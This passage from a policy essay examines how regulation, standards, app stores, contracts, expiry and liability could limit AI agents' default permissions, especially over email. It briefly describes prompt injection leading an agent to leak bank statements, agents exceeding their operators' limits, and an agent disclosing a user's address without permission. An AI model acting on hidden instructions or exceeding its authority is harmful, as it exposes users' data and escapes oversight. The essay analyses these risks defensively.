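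The dilemma has exceptions, because people can sometimes foresee a technology's harms early and change its defaults late. Koen Holtman foresaw in 1996 that companies could use cookies to build profiles, because he could see what the design allowed. Apple ended access to its advertising identifier in one release after nine years. Some of the dangers of agents can also be foreseen. For example, an agent with a token that lets it read all mail and write to anyone can leak mail. It is harder to predict how often this will happen and which safeguards will work.

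Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and actively looking for signs of error. That favours policies that lawmakers or companies can withdraw over policies that commit everyone to one design.

| Point of intervention | Lever | Who holds it | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product design | Data protection by default | EU data protection authorities | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | In force since 2018 |
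| Standards drafting | Shared formats and guidelines | Standards bodies and their members | Nobody, until a law, contract or gatekeeper requires them | Partly finished |
| Distribution | Store and directory rules | Google, Apple, agent makers | Developers who want a listing | In use |
| Distribution | Digital Markets Act | European Commission | The largest platforms | Google must open Android by July 2027 |
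| Purchase | Contract terms, administrator settings | Employers, governments | Suppliers and staff | Available, but many buyers don't use them |
| After release | Expiry, incident reports, liability | Lawmakers, courts, companies | Agent makers and organisations that use agents | Mostly voluntary, with new EU liability rules from 9 December |

### Data protection by default

Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the organisation collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. Violating this duty can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

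Regulators have used this duty against default settings that users could change. Ireland's data protection authority fined Instagram €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly because children's accounts were public by default. A mail agent would be a harder case, because a child's account clearly works without being public, while people can reasonably disagree about how much of a mailbox an agent needs.

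A general-purpose agent can start with little access to a user's mailbox and request more when a task needs it, as the MCP specification recommends. Its maker could argue that the agent's purpose is to do whatever the user asks, which might require any message, but that purpose becomes specific once the user asks for, say, a plumber's invoice. The harder problem is that the maker can't request a narrower scope than the mail provider offers.

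Article 25 also has two large gaps. It concerns personal data, so it limits what an agent can read much more effectively than what it can spend. It also binds only the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The second gap left browser makers free to accept third-party cookies. A person who runs OpenClaw on their own mail will usually fall outside the GDPR, because the law exempts purely personal or household activity.

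In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 71 pages of guidance for organisations that use agents. It covers both data controllers and the processors that handle data for them. These roles are hard to assign when one company's agent uses another company's service. According to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, such cases need specific analysis, and the controller has to design and document where the data goes.

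On 27 October the AEPD followed this with ten recommendations for ordinary users, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) put the advice against permanent authorisations in its headline. The AEPD tells people to:

- give an agent one folder or calendar instead of the whole account, and let it read but not change or delete without their approval;
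- avoid "always allow" unless they really need it and understand what it covers;
- require confirmation before the agent sends, shares, deletes, pays or accepts terms, and check the recipient, amount and attachment;
- avoid combining strangers' content, private information and the power to act in one task.

The AEPD warns that an instruction can guide the agent by stating limits, but those limits do not replace permissions. It also says no measure completely removes the risk from hidden instructions, so the best protection is to restrict what a deceived agent can do.

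This is good security advice, but users have to override the default to follow it, and few people do that. Much of the advice also applies only "when the service lets you", and mail services often don't. The AEPD warns users that they may be responsible for what they have allowed an agent to do, which puts some of the burden on them even though they have the least control over the settings.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends that providers offer features including permissions that a user can understand, configurable confirmation for high-impact actions, an activity history and an immediate stop (summarised in Hennis, 2026, *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*). These recommendations aren't binding, but they may influence companies because the AEPD enforces Article 25 of the GDPR and a company that ignores them takes some risk.

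### Standards for what an agent is and what it may do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidelines that many companies and governments use, but it doesn't regulate AI. In February it launched a programme for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the programme's three areas of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry's own standards, open protocols, and research on how to identify agents.

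The programme started with NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which invited comments on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and on how to issue and revoke its keys. NIST drew on the replies for an August blog post, *Back to the Future*, and published a second post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

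The August post argues that companies are repeating old mistakes in their hurry to deploy agents. People share their passwords with agents, and developers give agents long-lived tokens and leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST also warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue". It compares this to an attack in which criminals repeatedly send sign-in requests to a person's phone until the person accepts one. NIST acknowledges that there may be no standard for this problem yet.

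Standards for the other problems are further along. NIST points to several, some finished and some still in development. In the invoice task they would do the following:

| Work | Where | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF | A grant that specifies the plumber as sender and the accountant as recipient |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | IETF | A token that is useless to a thief who lacks the agent's key |
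| Transaction Tokens | IETF | Limits that follow the task from the agent to each tool it calls |
| Workload identity (WIMSE) | IETF | A way for services in different systems to check which program is calling |
| AuthZEN | OpenID Foundation | A common way for a mail tool to ask a separate policy service whether to allow a message |
| Agent credentials | FIDO | A credential linked to the user, so that a service can tell the two apart |

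An agent may hand part of a task to a second agent, which calls a tool, which calls Gmail. If each passes on all its authority, the last one in the chain can do far more than its part requires, even with better scopes. Transaction Tokens are meant to reduce the authority passed on at each step.

A format helps only if services use it. The OpenID Foundation develops standards for signing in to online services. In a March reply to NIST, one of its community groups described a gap between the detailed answers that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The group is cataloguing the security risks that this gap creates.

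The history of cookies gives good reason to doubt this lever. Browser makers ignored the IETF's rule on third-party cookies for fourteen years, and websites ignored Do Not Track. NIST's initiative is also meant to speed up the adoption of agents and secure American dominance as well as make agents safe, so NIST is unlikely to press for anything that makes agents much less convenient.

But standards can support other levers, because a regulator, a buyer or an app store can't easily require a narrow email permission until somebody has defined one. Commercial interests are also less one-sided than they were for cookies, because banks and shops want to recognise agents, while agent makers that expect to be blocked don't want theirs recognised. Adoption will therefore probably be quicker inside companies, where one employer controls the agent and many of the services it uses. NIST expects consumer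 agents to be harder, and thinks people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

### App stores and access to Android

Store rules have the best track record of any policy lever outside a company's own products. Google used them to end the old Android permission model and to limit which apps could read Gmail. Anthropic and OpenAI are now in a similar position because each runs a directory of tools that its agents can connect to. Either could refuse to list a mail tool that requests full access when it only needs to read and send.

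Platform companies that write rules for agents' default permissions often compete with the developers who have to follow them. European competition authorities objected to Apple's tracking prompt partly because Apple applied less strict requirements to its own apps. A rule is easier to defend if the platform's own agent has to follow it too.

The EU can require equal treatment under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission issued two binding decisions against Google. One requires Google to share search data with competitors. The other requires it to open Android to rival AI assistants, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*. That decision covers 11 Android features, according to *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals* (Sweezy, 2026).

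The European Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants on the grounds that rivals do not compete on equal terms, according to Público's *La Comisión Europea exige a Google que abra Android a IA* (2026). Rivals must get equal terms with Gemini, Google's own assistant (Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant*, 2026). The changes are legally binding (Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*), and Google has until July 2027 to make them available to users.

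The decision settles who gets access but leaves Google a lot of influence over how much. If Gemini starts with broad, lasting access to a phone, rivals can demand the same, and excessive permissions will spread to every assistant. If Gemini's access ends with each task, Google has a much stronger case for requiring the same of rivals. Google's choice for Gemini over the next seven months could become the norm for assistants on European Android phones. This is an inference from the equal-terms rule, and the details of the 11 features may limit how far it holds.

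Opening a phone to more assistants also gives attackers more targets. The Act lets a platform protect the operating system with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, provided it can justify them. Google and its rivals are likely to disagree about what is proportionate. The decision binds only Google, so a European bank or shop could still block an assistant inside its own app, as WeChat blocked the Doubao phone.

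### What buyers can require

An employer can set a default for thousands of people without waiting for a law. An administrator chooses which agents staff may use, what those agents can access and when they must ask for approval, and most employees will keep those settings.

In the survey that Zorz reports, 84 percent of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access their data, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent took. Most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, making it the least chosen option. Nandakumara attributes this to the difficulty of writing the definition and the fear of disrupting an agent that works.

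A large buyer can also change what suppliers sell. In 2007 the US government ordered its agencies to adopt standard security settings for Windows XP and Vista by February 2008. It also told them to require in new contracts that ordinary office software run without administrator rights. Companies that wanted federal customers had to make their programs work with less access. The order covered only federal computers, so home users kept the settings Microsoft shipped.

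Governments could write a similar condition for agents, and some of the text is ready. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Hennis suggests that private companies use the AEPD's list in the same way, asking each supplier to demonstrate the stop function and the activity history before connecting an agent.

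Strict terms can push employees to use their personal agents for work if the approved agent is much less useful. The AEPD evidently expects this, because it tells employees not to connect work email or documents to a personal AI account. Buyers can reduce the risk by starting with conditions that barely affect the agent's usefulness, such as a complete log and a list of systems the agent may reach. Small firms and individuals have less bargaining power, so they benefit from these terms only if suppliers find it easier to sell everyone the same product.

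### Grants that end

Once an agent is in use, the simplest correction is to let its access expire. From 2019, for example, European banking law required customers who let an app read their bank account to confirm their identity with the bank every 90 days, or the app lost access. App makers complained that the interruption drove customers away. The EU extended the period to 180 days in 2023, while the UK let apps confirm consent with customers directly.

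Mandatory expiry is workable, but a fixed date interrupts people who still want the service, and lawmakers come under pressure to relax the rule. Android automatically removes permissions from unused apps, which avoids most of this problem because it affects only people who have stopped using the app. An agent's access could end when its task does, or after a few weeks without use. Recurring work would need an exception. For example, a user could authorise the agent to forward a plumber's invoice every month, and that permission would still be much narrower than permanent access to all mail.

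Agent makers and mail providers could both do this now, since OAuth already supports short-lived tokens. NIST notes that companies commonly run short-lived agents, but that not all of these companies realise the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

Revocation is a weaker protection because it depends on the user remembering, and few Android users later withdrew a permission, but it still has to work for those who try. When a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Claude Cowork would have done badly by that standard, since Michael and Roesner could not permanently revoke its folder access within the app. Neither expiry nor revocation retrieves what an agent has already read. Wang Yuan, a Chinese data law scholar whom Sacks cites, therefore also proposes deleting data automatically after a set time. Wang would let consent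 change as the agent's work changes, but warns that too many pop-ups become ineffective.

### Published data on approvals and incidents

Most of what outsiders know about approval prompts in coding agents comes from figures that Anthropic chose to publish. A duty to publish such figures would let regulators and buyers compare companies and notice when a default had stopped working.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary reporting. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten practices for handling incidents with "super intelligence" agents, the government's current term for AI agents. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It recommends limiting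 an agent's access to what its task needs, notifying the government of incidents and sharing information publicly.

The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it. If hidden text made a mail agent send bank statements to a stranger, this would not count primarily as a control incident, although it could be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction is useful to engineers looking for a cause, but a public register that adopted it would omit the failure most closely linked to broad mail access.

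Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report how often a human driver took over. They used different criteria and drove on different roads, so the figures were a poor basis for comparison, though the press often used them to rank companies. Reports on agents would be more useful if they gave raw counts of attempts, refusals by a person or a model, and later disputes by users for a few defined actions, such as payments and messages to new recipients. Michael and Roesner add that companies must disclose when and how a model makes permission decisions. Without that, nobody could tell whether a low refusal rate reflected decisions by people or by software.

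No such common format exists yet. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on incidents in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop's report in November. The report leaves information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users for future work.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Liability rules can change a default without prescribing a design. The security researcher Ross Anderson gave an example from cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could often leave the customer to prove the fault. Anderson argued that American banks protected their systems better as a result, even though they spent less on security.

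Nandakumara told Zorz that courts and regulators have consistently held the organisation that deploys an agent accountable, and that British and Australian financial regulators expect a named person to answer for AI outcomes. This accountability gives employers much more reason to choose careful settings than it gives the agent's maker, even though the maker chooses the default.

The EU is about to move some of the risk to makers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defect will not have to prove that the maker was negligent. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It could apply if an agent deleted someone's family photos, but probably not if the agent sent their bank statements to a stranger,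 because a loss of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't covered. The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed outside a business. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

Liability could make approval prompts worse. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to ask about everything, because each click is evidence that the user authorised the action. Courts could remove most of this incentive by giving little weight to an approval if the company had reason to know that nobody was reading the prompts. Anthropic's published figures would make it hard for a maker of coding agents to claim it didn't know.

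Singapore has tried to combine several of these levers in one governance framework for agentic AI, which its media development authority published in January 2026. The law firm Andersen (2026) considers the framework's definition of agentic AI consistent with the AEPD's. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and inform and train users. They should also require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. The framework is voluntary, so a company that profits from broad access can disregard it, but the government can also revise it without passing a law. That flexibility is close to what Collingridge recommended for a technology whose effects are still uncertain.

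### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

A binding rule is harder to ignore but harder to correct. The EU's AI Act is the most important test, because Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, while one that forwards invoices or orders groceries would not.

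Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The only fixed approval rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their face or other biometric features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

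These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses. European standards bodies are writing the technical standards that makers can follow to show compliance. An approval prompt is easy to specify and audit, so these standards could turn a flexible duty into a requirement for prompts that lawmakers never chose.

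A general rule that people must approve each action would preserve a weak check in at least some products. In Anthropic's 1,053-person test, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer that such a rule might displace. In 2022, the scholar Ben Green found a similar problem outside coding. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what those policies expect. Green also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame to the systems' human overseers.

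Defenders of such a duty can reply that people do much better when an agent asks rarely and clearly, as in Yan's study, and that a person can be held to account but a model cannot. These are good reasons to require approval for a few serious actions, but not for every action, because the extra prompts probably weaken attention to the important ones. Lorenzo Cotino, the AEPD's president, takes a position between the two. He expects AI to require more human control but thinks that supervision will have to be automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026).

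### Prescribing a prompt or prescribing a result

Lawmakers could instead specify what an agent must achieve and let companies choose the method. For example, they could cap the rate of unauthorised actions. Suppose an agent attempts 10 of these in every 10,000 actions, and the law allows no more than two to go ahead. At the rates in Anthropic's test, human approval would let about nine through and automated review about one. The company would have to use automated review or another method that met the limit, and could switch when a better one appeared.

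Checking compliance takes a lot of data. If an agent's true rate of unauthorised actions is 2 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in n actions is 0.9998ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 15,000. An inspector would therefore need to see about 15,000 actions, none of them unauthorised, to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below the limit. That many actions are easy to collect for a popular coding agent but hard for one that arranges a few mortgages a week. The result also holds only under the test's conditions, and attackers will look for conditions it didn't cover.

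Companies could also lower their reported failure rates by counting harmless actions. If 5 of an agent's 1,000 payments are unauthorised, its failure rate is 0.5 percent. Adding 99,000 harmless file reads to the total lowers the rate to 0.005 percent. The rule would therefore have to set separate limits for payments, deletions and messages. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as unauthorised, which Anthropic's reviewer sometimes misjudged in real sessions.

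Another option is to require that actions be reversible. A mail agent could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a file agent could keep deleted files for a month. EU law already lets consumers cancel most online orders within 14 days. But nobody can undo a disclosure. Michael and Roesner cite a September report in *The Guardian* that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which brought a buyer to the house.

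| Rule | What a company must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | That a prompt appeared | People approve without reading |
| Ask before payments, deletions and messages to new recipients | That a clear prompt appeared | The list of actions goes out of date |
| Keep unauthorised actions below a set rate | Results from tests or real use | Needs agreed definitions and a lot of data |
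| Make actions reversible | That the user can undo them in time | Cannot undo a disclosure |

Reversibility is probably the best rule for files and most purchases, because it protects people who weren't paying attention and doesn't require predicting which check will work. A limit on failures suits frequent actions that can be measured. A plainly worded prompt is worth the interruption for the few actions that are serious, rare and impossible to undo, such as sending private documents to a new recipient.

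Lawmakers who prescribe a prompt can limit the damage from a mistake by giving the rule an end date. The EU's 2009 consent rule for cookies had none, and lawmakers are still trying to reduce the number of banners. If a rule on approval prompts expired after three years, its supporters could renew it only by showing that people were reading the prompts.
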